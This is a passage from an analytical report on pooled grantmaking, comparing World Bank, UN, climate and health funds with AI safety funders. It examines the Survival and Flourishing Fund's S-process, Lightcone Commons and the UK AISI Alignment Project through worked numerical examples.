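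By fiscal 2024, the World Bank had 67 umbrella funds and 229 standalone ones (World Bank, 2024). The total of 296 is almost three-quarters below the 2010 figure, but the real fall is smaller because an umbrella programme can contain several trust funds, and the 2010 count included financial intermediary funds and funds for the Bank's private-sector arm. Over the same period, the number of financial intermediary funds rose from 16 to 27. They received $10.6 billion in 2024, compared with $7.2 billion for the other trust funds.

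The reform seems to have worked where the Bank could turn down a new fund, but to have done little where senior politicians wanted one. There is also no proof that consolidation helped recipients. In its brochure, the Bank promises less fragmentation and better alignment with countries' priorities, but it does not compare recipients' paperwork or results before and after. The problem extends beyond the World Bank. The Asian Development Bank's *Corporate Evaluation on ADB-Administered Trust Funds and Other Cofinancing, 2015–2024* (2025), which covered 61 trust funds, concluded that they add value but need reform.

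### United Nations pooled funds

Several UN agencies can draw on one inter-agency pooled fund. The UN's Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office (MPTFO) administers many of these funds under a strict division of roles. It holds the money and pays it out, a steering committee of governments, UN officials and others chooses what to fund, and UN agencies, governments or nonprofits do the work. Pooled funds received $3 billion, or 4.4%, of the UN system's $68.3 billion revenue in 2024, according to the MPTFO's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

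UN member states have twice promised to improve how they fund the UN's development work. Their first "Funding Compact", in 2019, aimed to raise core contributions, which agencies may spend as they choose, to 30% of voluntary development funding. The share rose only from 19.4% in 2017 to 21% in 2021, according to Devpolicy's *Pooled funding supports best practices in UN development work* (2024). The second compact, in 2024, called for governments to channel 30% of their earmarked development contributions through pooled funds by 2027. UNSDG, the UN's coordinating group for development, puts that share at 11.4% in 2022 and 11.1% in 2023, and MPTFO reports 12.6% for 2024. If it keeps rising by 1.5 points a year, as it did in 2024, it will reach about 17% in 2027.

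An older measure, which also counts non-government contributors, shows a steeper decline. On that measure, pooled funds' share of earmarked development money fell from 12.3% in 2021 to 8.9% in 2022 (United Nations, 2024), and to 8.1% in 2023. Yet thematic funds run by single agencies grew for the sixth year in a row in 2022, to a record $2 billion. Donors seem willing to loosen their restrictions as long as they can choose the agency. The Secretary-General admitted that the compact had not had the desired impact (United Nations, 2025). A voluntary target evidently doesn't outweigh donors' reasons for keeping their money separate.

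UN pooled funds also vary greatly in size. The table shows what donors paid into MPTFO's funds in 2025, with averages calculated from the office's totals.

| Type of fund | Number | Paid in during 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional | 3 | $97.3M | $32.4M |
| Global | 30 | $501.5M | $16.7M |
| Country | 25 | $141.3M | $5.7M |
| Joint programme of a few agencies | 30 | $77.6M | $2.6M |

These 88 funds account for essentially all the money the office received that year, so about 43 of the 131 active funds apparently received nothing new. The office still helped set up 11 more, and two new country funds had combined deposits of only $3 million.

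Administration is cheap even for the small funds. MPTFO's standard charge is 1% of contributions, and a UN agency that spends the money usually adds 7% for its indirect costs, which leaves about $92.50 of every $100 for the programme. The World Bank usually charged trust fund donors 2% to 5% at the time of its evaluation. One percent of an average joint programme is only $26,000, but MPTFO can work for that little because its 131 funds share lawyers, accountants and software.

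Decision-making is harder for funds to share. If each fund had its own secretariat to prepare its committee's work, at $300,000 a year, that would take less than 2% of the average global fund's annual income, 5% of a country fund's and almost 12% of a joint programme's. A fund's minimum viable size therefore depends on which costs it has to cover alone.

Pooling also gives little protection when donors cut back at the same time. According to MOPAN, some UN organisations lost up to half of their funding in 2025, mainly because the United States and European countries reduced their aid budgets. Payments into MPTFO's country funds fell by 40% that year.

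### Climate and health funds

Some of the largest thematic funds are for climate and health. Aid specialists call thematic funds "vertical" because each pursues a single issue across many countries. These funds have achieved things that general aid did not. The World Bank evaluators thought trust funds added most when they paid for global public goods, such as disease control, because the Bank's usual method of lending to one country at a time doesn't suit such goods.

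Vertical funds run into difficulties when they have to fit in with a country's own plans. Rwanda's government saw AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria as parts of a wider health problem and had trouble persuading the Global Fund to support the whole health system. Some country studies found that the Global Fund had drawn skilled staff away from the rest of the health service. Vertical funds later began to support health systems too, and set up a joint platform with the World Bank to do so. But the evaluators thought this also had a drawback, because the more a vertical fund pays for general services, the less it has of its original reason for being separate.

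In December 2023, more than a decade after the World Bank's evaluators described these problems, governments, global health funds and civil society groups addressed them in the Lusaka Agenda. The agenda calls for bodies such as the Global Fund and the vaccine alliance Gavi to strengthen primary care, coordinate with each other and work through countries' own plans and systems, but it cannot merge funds or make them use a common form.

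Before an organisation can submit projects to a climate fund, the fund must accredit it by checking its finances, safeguards and management. At the Green Climate Fund, accreditation has often taken more than two years, and project approval takes further time. Big development banks can go through accreditation at several funds, but a small national organisation may be unable to complete it at even one. In 2024, an expert group working for the G20 reviewed the Green Climate Fund, the Adaptation Fund, the Global Environment Facility and the Climate Investment Funds. The group found them slow and hard to use, and recommended that they simplify their procedures and work more like a single system.

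### Philanthropic collaboratives

Private donors also pool money, usually on a smaller scale. The Bridgespan Group, a nonprofit that advises philanthropists, surveyed about 100 such funds for *Releasing the Potential of Philanthropic Collaborations* (2021). Together the funds gave away $2 to $3 billion in 2020 and said they could handle about $15 billion a year. They resemble AI safety funds more closely than UN or World Bank funds do, because their donors are private and their grantees are mostly nonprofits.

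But the survey shows only that the funds' managers wanted to grow. They were looking for donors, so they had reason to be optimistic about how much they could spend well. Proper evidence would be a comparison of a collaborative's grants with the ones its donors would have made alone, and such comparisons are rare. The public funds have a longer and less flattering record, largely because outside evaluators have examined them.

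### What aid research says about fragmentation

Economists have tried to measure whether having many donors makes aid less effective. *Proliferation and Fragmentation* (Acharya, de Lima and Moore, 2006) lists ways that having many donors could raise transaction costs. Because the paper could not measure those costs directly, it measured how thinly each donor spread its aid and how many sources each recipient relied on. The donors that spread their aid most thinly tended to give to the recipients with the most fragmented aid, so the burden was concentrated on a small group of countries.

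*Donor Fragmentation and Bureaucratic Quality in Aid Recipients* (Knack and Rahman, 2007) proposes that donors can weaken a country's civil service by hiring away capable staff for their own projects. A donor that supplies most of the country's aid suffers when the civil service gets worse, so it has more reason to hold back than a donor with a small share. Across countries, Knack and Rahman found that more fragmented aid went with declining bureaucratic quality. This fits their explanation, though fragmented aid and a weakening civil service could also have a common cause, such as political instability.

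In *Aid Fragmentation and Effectiveness* (2017), Gehring, Michaelowa, Dreher and colleagues re-examined whether fragmentation makes aid less effective, using several measures of fragmentation and looking at economic growth, the quality of bureaucracy and education. The results differed by outcome and by measure, and they did not support the claim that fragmentation generally makes aid less effective. The number of donors alone is therefore a poor argument for or against a new fund. The case against one has to rest on a particular burden that the fund would add.

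A common measure of fragmentation is one divided by the sum of the donors' squared shares of the money. It gives the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same concentration. This number is 3.0 for the thirteen AI safety funders in Manifund's bulletin and 3.1 for the six that take general applications. By this measure, AI safety money is concentrated, and a fourth large funder would be welcome, but the case for a fourteenth small fund with its own application form is weaker.

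### Which lessons hold for AI safety

Much of the criticism of aid funds rests on the view that aid should follow the recipient country's priorities, pass through its budget and strengthen its civil service. An AI safety group has no electorate or national plan, and nobody expects a grant to build up a state, so the arguments about country ownership and the evidence on bureaucratic quality don't apply. Earmarking can still distort a research group's priorities, but that depends on the terms of the grant, not the number of funds.

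Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so the mechanism behind Knack and Rahman's result may apply here in another form. If a new fund hires two people from an existing funder, the field gains another decision-maker but no more capacity to assess applications. The fund would do better to recruit researchers who aren't yet making grants, or to borrow them part-time, though that takes time from their research.

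The older funds' problem of duplicated procedures does apply to new funds, and it hurts small applicants most. If the Corrigibility Research Fund's 100 or more applicants had each spent 20 hours applying, their time, at $100 an hour, would have been worth at least $200,000, more than the $132,000 they were competing for. The two amounts would be equal at about 13 hours per applicant. For grantmaking.ai's $1 million round, the break-even point is about 17 hours. A 45-minute form is far below both figures, so a small fund can justify its existence if it asks little of applicants.

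AI safety groups face a milder version of climate accreditation, since each funder may check their legal status, finances and conflicts of interest. Even a two-month check would be too slow for the four researchers in the earlier example, who have six weeks of money left. Funders can accept one another's checks, or rely on those of the group's fiscal sponsor, and still judge the research themselves.

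A new fund also risks being too small. To cover its costs, it must distribute each year at least its fixed annual cost divided by the fee donors will accept. Suppose it needs a full-time manager at $200,000 a year and $50,000 of legal and accounting work. With a 5% fee, the minimum is $5 million a year. The Transformative AI Fund, at $4 million a year, would need a fee of a little over 6% to cover the same costs. If a host organisation did the legal and accounting work for $10,000, as MPTFO does cheaply for UN funds, the minimum at a 5% fee would drop to $4.2 million. Part-time evaluators could lower it further.

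The World Bank's finding that trust funds brought no extra money applies only partly to AI safety funds. A government usually has a fixed aid budget, but a private donor can decide to give more. A fund with a distinct identity, such as one that refuses money from AI companies, may attract people who would otherwise give nothing to AI safety. Moskovitz's contributions to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons are more like government aid, because he already gave to the field through Coefficient Giving. A founder should ask each prospective donor where the money would otherwise go, and count only what is new to the field.

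Two more of the Bank's lessons are easy to follow. Donors should settle a fund's purpose and rules, then leave individual grants to the people they have appointed. The 18-of-20 result comes from a small sample in a different field, but the explanation, that a donor's veto adds delay and makes it unclear who is responsible for a bad choice, is plausible in any field. A fund that makes many small grants should also decide in advance how it will find out which ones worked. BlueDot's 1,276 grants are too many for a detailed report on each, but following up a random sample of 50 would cost little and would show more than a collection of success stories.

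No institution in AI safety can refuse permission for new funds, as the World Bank did. Founders would have to apply the Bank's rule to themselves and start a separate fund only if no existing one can accommodate its purpose. A donor who wants more work on evaluations, for example, could first ask an existing fund to run a restricted pot with the same application form and staff. If the fund agrees, there is little reason to start another.

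### The case for several independent funds

Sometimes a donor has a good reason to refuse that arrangement, because existing institutions can be wrong and a separate fund lets someone act on a different judgment. A senior British official told the World Bank evaluators that the large global funds were "an expression of impatience with the existing multilateral system". In AI safety, the Tactical Opportunities Fund acted on a different judgment when Coefficient was slow to back technical research.

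The number of funds this justifies depends on how often they disagree. In the previous section's example, each funder had a 60% chance of refusing a particular good project. Suppose that half of the time all funders share an opinion, because they have talked to the same people, and the other half they judge independently. The chance that all *n* funders refuse is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ.

A second funder reduces the chance that every funder refuses the project from 60% to 48%, and a third reduces it to 41%. The sixth reduces it only from 34% to 32%, but adds another set of fixed costs and another chance that something harmful gets funded. If funders shared opinions only a fifth of the time, all six would refuse the project 16% of the time instead of 32%. A new fund therefore protects unpopular ideas mainly by bringing in evaluators whose views differ from those of existing funders. If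 it takes advice from the same few people, it adds very little protection and gives applicants another form to fill in.

Funds can share administration and still make independent decisions. MPTFO's steering committees make their own choices while one office handles the contracts and payments for all of them. AI safety funds could likewise share a host, one set of legal checks and an application form, and each fund could still back a project that the others had refused. This keeps most of the protection that independent decisions provide and removes much of the duplicated work. But if the host loses its charitable status or freezes payments, every fund it serves stops at once, so each fund should keep a copy of its records and have the right to move its money elsewhere.

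## Allocating a pooled fund by committee or by the S-process

A pooled fund must produce one list of grants, though its evaluators often disagree. Most committees settle disagreements by voting on each application. In the S-process, each evaluator directs part of the budget, and the donors decide how large each part is. The difference matters most for proposals that a few evaluators love and the rest dislike.

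### The Long-Term Future Fund's committee

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. Its managers worked part-time, mostly alongside other jobs in the field. They scored applications and voted on which to fund.

Managers like these can judge a technical proposal without outside reviewers. If they stay for several years, they also remember what a grantee promised last time. But they often know the applicants personally, and their other jobs leave them less time for the fund.

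Voting can work against unusual proposals. Suppose five managers score each application out of 10, and the fund pays for anything that averages at least 6. One proposal extends a well-known line of research and scores 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7, an average of 6.4. Another starts from an idea that most of the field has dismissed and scores 10, 9, 4, 3 and 3, an average of 5.8. The fund turns down the second proposal, although two of the five managers think it is excellent. Applicants who notice this will write proposals that no manager dislikes.

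A committee could instead fund any proposal that one manager scores at 9 or above, or give each manager a small budget to spend alone. Either change would fund the unusual proposal, but it would also fund more bad ones, since three low scores may mean that three people noticed a flaw.

The Long-Term Future Fund also faced an obstacle that a different voting rule would not have removed. According to Manifund, its outgoing managers blamed the fund's closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy.

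### Dividing a budget with value curves

The "S" in S-process stands for "simulation". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the main steps. Each evaluator, or "recommender", first draws a marginal value function for each application. This curve shows the value of the next dollar at every grant size. It usually falls, because a group spends its first money on what it needs most. Evaluators then discuss the applications and adjust their curves.

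Suppose an evaluator has $200,000 to divide between two projects. The value of the next dollar to project X falls in a straight line from 10 to 0 at $200,000. For project Y, it falls from 6 to 0 at $300,000. If *x* and *y* are the two grants in thousands of dollars, the next dollar is worth 10 − *x*/20 at X and 6 − *y*/50 at Y. The best division makes these equal:

10 − *x*/20 = 6 − *y*/50, where *x* + *y* = 200

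X gets the first $80,000, because until then its next dollar is worth more than 6. After that, both projects receive money at rates that keep their next dollars equally valuable. X's curve falls two and a half times as fast as Y's, so Y gets five dollars for every two that go to X. When the money runs out, X has about $114,000 and Y about $86,000, and another dollar to either would be worth about 4.3.

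Only the relative heights of the curves matter here, so an evaluator who exaggerates by doubling every number gets the same division.

The curves also cover spending beyond the budget. If the evaluator had another $100,000, about $71,000 of it would go to Y. The fund used this kind of information in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which gave other donors recommendations beyond what Tallinn had paid for. A committee that only votes yes or no can't tell other donors how much more a grantee could use.

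The method is less suited to a project that is useless below a certain budget. If Y needed $120,000 to hire anyone, a grant of $86,000 would achieve nothing. The evaluator would have to notice this and give Y either the full $120,000 or no money.

### Choosing whose judgment to follow

The funder also draws curves, but for evaluators instead of projects. Suppose the funder has $1 million and two evaluators, Ana and Ben. The value of letting an evaluator direct the next dollar starts at 10 for Ana and 5 for Ben, and falls to 0 at $1 million for both. By the same arithmetic, Ana directs about $667,000 and Ben about $333,000.

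The software then simulates how the money would be spent if the funder delegated it in different ways. The evaluators in effect take turns, each giving the next dollars to the project highest on their list. When Ana gives to a project, it also moves further along Ben's curve, because it now has more money and needs his less. In 2025, the funder could also make final adjustments to the grants after seeing the results.

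The unusual proposal from the committee example does better under this system. The two managers who scored it 10 and 9 could pay for it from their own shares, and the other three would spend theirs elsewhere.

The fund also runs a simulated evaluator alongside its human ones. This "Synthetic Mean Recommender" uses the average of everyone's curves, so it works much like an averaging committee. In 2025, it recommended money for 31 of the 88 grants and nothing for the rest, one of which gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $1.6 million. Three evaluators in the fund's "Freedom Track" directed 97% of that money.

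The comparison exaggerates the effect of averaging. The simulated evaluator had only a tenth of the money and would have funded more projects with all of it. It also had no reason to support projects that the others had already funded well. Even so, 30 of the 88 grants got all their money from a single group of three to six evaluators, so a sizeable part of the round went to projects without broad support.

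Giving each evaluator a budget also makes it easier for a bad project to get some money, just as having several independent funders does. But a mistaken evaluator can misspend only the share they direct, and the funder can reduce it next time.

### Splitting the bill between funders

When more than one funder wants the same project, the process must also decide who pays for it. In Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, those funders share the cost in proportion to their total budgets in the round, up to the amount that each is willing to see the project receive.

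Suppose one funder has $9 million and wants a project to get up to $100,000. Another has $3 million and wants it to get up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 in total.

If the larger funder hides its interest, the smaller one pays the whole $150,000. The project receives the same amount, and the larger funder saves $75,000 for something else.

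Lightcone Commons has no rule that prevents people from gaming the system, but it makes doing so awkward. By default, all funders and evaluators can see an evaluator's order of priorities. Whenever a funder changes its budget or its choices, the others may respond, and the round closes only when everyone approves the final grants. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious.

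That seems right for a funder who praises a project and then drops it when someone else offers to pay, but it is less convincing for one who never mentions the project, because others can't distinguish silence from indifference. A funder who relies on independent evaluators can't hide its interest as easily, since the evaluators would have to misstate their own views. As with any funders who wait for each other, both may hold back and leave the project unfunded.

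A funder can also pay less, without being dishonest, by bringing less money to the round. If the larger funder brought only $3 million and spent its other $6 million elsewhere, it would pay $50,000 for this project and the smaller funder would pay $100,000. Going by their tentative pledges for Lightcone's first round, Moskovitz would pay half as much as Tallinn for a grant they both wanted, and the money Moskovitz gives through Coefficient wouldn't be counted.

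The rule also covers only money inside the round. In 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a round at the same time as Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with similar applicants. Tallinn was the largest funder of both. According to the fund's announcement, the organisers settled the Lightspeed amounts first and entered them into the fund's round to avoid paying twice for the same work. Two funds can coordinate this way without sharing software if one is willing to decide first.

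### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The fund's 2026 Main Round was by far its largest. It closed to applications on 22 April and published recommendations on 30 September. By 15 October, after some revisions, it had recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants to 114 organisations, according to Manifund. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Manifund calls this the fund's first round with more than one funder, but the 2023 announcement refers to "Funders" in the plural.

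Twelve evaluators worked in three tracks. Six were in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and three in the Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to "empower the disempowered". Evaluators could consider eligible applications in any track. The table compares the fund's estimates with what it eventually recommended, in millions of dollars.

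| Evaluators | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none given | 3.58 | none given | 10.40 |
| Total | 10–20 | 34.33 | 14–28 | 63.13 |

The Freedom Track's three evaluators directed about half of the 2026 money, over $10 million each on average. The funders decided at the end how much each track's evaluators would control, so a track's published budget was a poor guide to that amount. A track's name was also a poor guide to the projects its evaluators recommended. In 2025, evaluators often recommended applications from outside their own track, and applications aimed only at freedom received just $1.11 million from all tracks combined.

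The totals are also hard to predict. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, no round from 2019 to 2024 fell below its estimated range, and most reached or passed the top. The 2026 total was more than twice the upper estimate. The extra money is good for grantees but makes planning difficult, because a group that saw $14 million to $28 million advertised might have asked for too little or not applied.

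The 2026 round also produced a dispute about advocacy. During the round, the organisers tried to introduce eligibility rules that would have excluded many advocacy projects. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the rounds, says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI.

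The first of these exclusions is fairly clear. The second requires predicting how the public will react, and reasonable people will disagree about that. It could also conflict with Tallinn's own priorities, which include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. Work on new laws often involves advocacy, some of which will make people angry.

In September, the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. He also said that the company had not made some of the grants evaluators recommended. The organisation handling the grants, rather than the evaluators or the curves, decided the outcome for those applicants.

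The company responded by setting up an advisory panel of nine outside organisations and asking them for a positive, negative or abstaining opinion on 30 to 35 disputed grants. According to Manifund, the company says that the panel cannot decide anything and that earlier messages wrongly described it as able to approve or veto grants.

Manifund names four of the nine: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Three of them received grants totalling almost $2 million from the fund's 2025 round. These organisations know the field well but may compete with the groups they assess. It would be hard to find nine informed organisations without such ties in a field this small, so the fund should at least publish all nine names and have members abstain from assessing competitors.

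The S-process prevents a majority of evaluators from blocking a minority's favourite project. That makes it especially important to decide who else can block a grant, and on what grounds, before anyone applies. Adding an exclusion halfway through wastes the time of the applicants it rules out and of everyone who has already assessed them.

### Complaints from inside the process

In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2026) criticised the fund after serving as an evaluator in the same round. He thought its grants were moderately good, and roughly guessed that they achieve more than half of what a better system would with the same budget. He gave no calculation, but if he is right, the lost value could be tens of millions of dollars, far more than the process costs to run.

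Much of his criticism concerns workload. The organisers told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, and he found that the required tasks alone took much longer. One task was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring his interest in each, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. Evaluators also had to assess at least 50 applications, which left about 35 minutes for each in the other 29 hours if they attended no meetings. At 30 hours each, the twelve evaluators would have directed about $175,000 per hour of work.

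Most evaluators probably worked more than 30 hours. Mowshowitz says he has always exceeded that figure, sometimes several times over. Even so, he wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that nobody could seriously investigate every promising application and that he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. The weighting of evaluators adds to the pressure because, as Stein-Perlman points out, an evaluator who puts in more time tends to direct more money.

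The organisers replied that they had received about 200 proposals, compared with about 120 in 2025. Evaluators had to familiarise themselves with all of them but form opinions on only 50, and they could use the software to divide up the rest. This fairly corrects the claim that labour was undivided, but it doesn't answer the complaint about hours, because each evaluator still had to at least skim about 80 more proposals.

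Stein-Perlman also called the application exceptionally long. He thinks he read none in full, and he says evaluators often relied on AI summaries. The organisers said a shorter form would attract more low-effort applications, but this argument would be stronger if evaluators read the answers. A commenter used to American medical research grant applications, which can exceed 100 pages, found the form easy by comparison but noticed near-duplicate questions. A short form for everyone, with further questions only for applicants who interest an evaluator, would spare most groups the extra work.

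Stein-Perlman also believed that some evaluators had drawn value curves that didn't represent their views. One experienced evaluator gave every applicant a value of zero beyond $1.7 million, and changed some of these curves after he objected. Another participant, who suspected that the example was about him, said his choice made more sense in context but endorsed the criticism as a whole.

How much a badly drawn curve matters depends on the mistake. For the table, suppose again that the projects are X and Y, but that the evaluator draws only X's curve correctly.

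| Curve the evaluator draws for Y | X gets | Y gets | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $114,000 | $86,000 | none |
| Reaches zero at $150,000 instead of $300,000 | $133,000 | $67,000 | 1% |
| Half the correct height throughout | $150,000 | $50,000 | 3.5% |
| Zero throughout | $200,000 | $0 | 20% |

Underestimating Y's value by half loses only 3.5% of the total value, because the misdirected money still goes to another good project. Ignoring Y loses six times as much. An evaluator with limited time should therefore worry more about dismissing a good project too quickly than about the exact slope of each curve. Ending a curve too early does little harm when budgets are small, but it does more in a $63 million round, where some organisations can use several million dollars each.

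Matching pledges caused particular confusion. The fund introduced them in 2025 and gave applicants who accepted them a boost in the algorithm, to reflect the outside money that a match might attract. That year it recommended $9.7 million as matching pledges, more than a quarter of the total. Stein-Perlman said that evaluators learned the details only at the very end of the 2026 process, and he expected that several had left the settings at their defaults. If so, some of the resulting recommendations reflect the designers' assumptions more than the evaluators' opinions.

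Applicants also wait a long time for money. More than five months passed between the application deadline and the announcement, and the fund expected to pay by the end of the year. The four researchers in the earlier example, with six weeks of money left, would have run out in early June. The fund's faster "speculation grants" can cover some groups in the meantime, and the organisers said they had approved over $8 million of these in April and May. Plans also change in five months, so evaluators may be judging a project that has changed since the application.

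S-process evaluators change from round to round. Nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next, whereas a standing committee can ask a grantee about last year's promises. By default, the evaluators also lack information that professional grantmakers have. Stein-Perlman thought they paid too little attention to how much money applicants had left and whether Good Ventures would fund them anyway.

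He also objected that the process leaves little room for confidential grants, coordination with outside funders or steering a grantee's work. He refers to another essay, *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, for more on such problems, and believes a better-run process could overcome some of them. Others may be harder to avoid, because a grant is difficult to keep confidential when a dozen evaluators can read the application, and an evaluator who serves for one round can't guide a project for two years.

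The organisers disputed several smaller points. They said they had chosen the proposals' short names by hand, whereas Stein-Perlman thought an AI model had written them. They also said a bug that stopped evaluators from finishing the skimming task had affected three proposals, and that the organisers had fixed it within a day. When they checked his report that the software deleted his notes, they found one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost text.

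These accounts come from a few of the twelve evaluators. Mowshowitz thought Stein-Perlman's specific criticisms were valid but still viewed the process positively overall. Both have since become evaluators for Lightcone Commons, which pays evaluators a share of the money they direct, so neither is a neutral judge of the two systems. Stein-Perlman was already hoping that the fund's donors would switch to Habryka's system if it proved better. Still, the organisers confirmed the rise in applications, and the delay is clear from the round's dates.

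### What Lightcone Commons changed

Lightcone Commons keeps the value curves but drops most of the other requirements. Evaluators no longer have to look at every application, attend meetings or follow a set way of using AI tools. It has no tracks and gives matching pledges no special treatment. Applicants don't need a speculation grant to be considered on equal terms, although "direct grantors" can make some quick grants between rounds.

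The application form has four required parts: what the applicant is working on, what the money would pay for, who is involved and the practical details. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, applicants can keep editing after they submit, so they can keep their plans current even if months pass before someone reads them. By default, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor on the platform can see an application, so confidentiality remains a problem.

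Letting evaluators specialise should reduce their workload, but it could also leave some applications without an evaluator. Suppose 1,000 groups apply and each of fifteen evaluators reads 100 applications at random. No evaluator would read about one application in five. In practice the share could be larger, because evaluators are likely to choose many of the same familiar names. A screening team reads and tags every application, but this helps only if the tags lead evaluators to projects they would otherwise miss. The platform should publish how many applications received no assessment beyond screening.

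It also plans to keep evaluators for longer. New evaluators should expect at least 40 to 50 hours of initial work and then 20 to 30 hours each round. In later rounds they will be able to read colleagues' earlier comments on an organisation. This restores some of the institutional memory a committee has.

The time a funder must spend depends on how much it relies on evaluators. Lightcone estimates two to three hours for a funder that brings its own evaluator, about 10 hours if it must first study the available evaluators, and around 50 if it wants to choose projects directly. All three take much less time than running a foundation.

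If the first round totals $45 million, the evaluators' full 2% fee will be $900,000, or $60,000 each on average. At the minimum workload, that is at least $750 an hour. The platform's 3% fee would be $1.35 million. Actual fees will be lower, partly because Lightcone agreed to charge nothing on the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution.

An evaluator who is paid a percentage earns more by persuading funders to hand over more money, and earns nothing by advising them to keep it. Funders can protect themselves by checking an evaluator's old recommendations before trusting them again, but the results of research grants often take years to appear. A fixed fee per round would remove this incentive, though it would give evaluators less reason to put in extra hours.

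Lightcone also differs in that no evaluator or funder can block another's grant. Lightcone may refuse to pass money through its own charity or company, but the funder can then pay the grantee directly. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund had worked this way in 2026, Tallinn or Moskovitz could have paid the disputed advocacy groups without the organisers' help. The drawback is that participants can only argue against a grant, even when most of them consider it harmful.

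The first round closed to applications on 23 August 2026 and was due to produce recommendations around 23 October. By 14 November, Lightcone Commons had announced that its decisions were final and posted a report on what it had funded. At least one grantee, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, had already said on 1 November that it would receive $275,000. That was ten weeks after the application deadline, compared with 23 weeks at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

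The size of the round was no easier to predict than the previous round's. At launch, Habryka expected $15 million to $25 million. By 12 October, Nathan Young, one of the evaluators, expected around $50 million, and on 1 November the platform's estimate was about $45 million. This uncertainty is part of the design, because funders can join, leave or change their budgets until the end. Applicants get a quicker answer but still can't know in advance how much money is available.

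Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, with an average wait of two to three weeks. That would be quick enough for the four researchers. But evaluators must commit at least 20 to 30 hours per round, so unless shorter rounds need much less work, twelve rounds would take a part-time evaluator 240 to 360 hours a year.

The evaluators also overlap with those of other funders. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and Caleb Parikh advises it. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares were evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, and Stein-Perlman was one in 2026. Their experience is valuable, but an applicant they have already turned down elsewhere gains little from applying again.

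### When a committee is the better choice

The S-process compares applications with one another, so it has to collect them into rounds. A committee can decide on each application as it arrives, but it needs a standard for what to fund. It will leave money unspent if the standard is too high and use up the budget before better proposals appear if it is too low.

A fund could combine the two methods by running the S-process occasionally and having a committee make grants between rounds. In the example with projects X and Y, the budget ran out when another dollar was worth 4.3. If the fund expected similar applications and a similar budget in the following months, its committee could use 4.3 as a standard and increase each new grant until the next dollar was worth less than that. Another full round, perhaps a year later, would show whether the standard was still right.

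The S-process also has fixed costs. Twelve evaluators working 30 hours each at $100 an hour cost $36,000 per round. Four rounds a year would cost $144,000, or 3.6% of what the Transformative AI Fund expects to give in 2026. For a $63 million round, $36,000 is less than 0.1%. Software adds much more. Survival and Flourishing Corp is advertising for engineers at $250,000 to $350,000 a year.

A new fund that gives away a few million dollars should therefore not build its own system. It can decide by committee and give each member a small budget for proposals that the others would vote down. When it wants to share the cost of larger grants, it can keep its committee and join a Lightcone round as a funder, with its own staff as evaluators. The Long-Term Future Fund did something similar in its last months, when it put about $2 million into Lightcone's first round to finish funding its remaining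 applicants.

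## Combining money from governments, AI companies and foundations

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons get most of their money from a few rich individuals. Governments and AI companies also pay for outside safety research, often by joining foundations in a single call for proposals. The US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy ran a joint programme of this kind in 2023. The partners in some newer programmes include the companies whose models the researchers study, so it matters more who holds each partner's money and how much say the money gives that partner.

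### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Six new partners helped raise the total to £27 million in February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project's coalition has sixteen members, including government agencies and research institutes in Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as four companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rest are foundations and investors, such as Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

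OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or 21% of the total, and is the only partner whose contribution UK AISI's announcement specifies. The fund is worth about $36 million, roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025. ARIA, one of the partners, had already announced a project of its own called Safeguarded AI. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts that project at £59 million, more than twice the size of the fund.

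UK AISI selected projects in two stages. Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent more than 800 expressions of interest, each with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the deliverables and 200 on the budget. UK AISI's "Research Sponsors", the experts who would later advise the projects, scored them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted applicant then had three or four weeks to develop a full proposal with a Sponsor's help. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board chose 60 projects to fund, which was 59% of the shortlist and at most 7.5% of all applicants.

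UK AISI kept Sponsors off the final panel so that nobody would judge a proposal they had helped to write. But about 94% of the rejections came in the first stage, when the Sponsors did the scoring.

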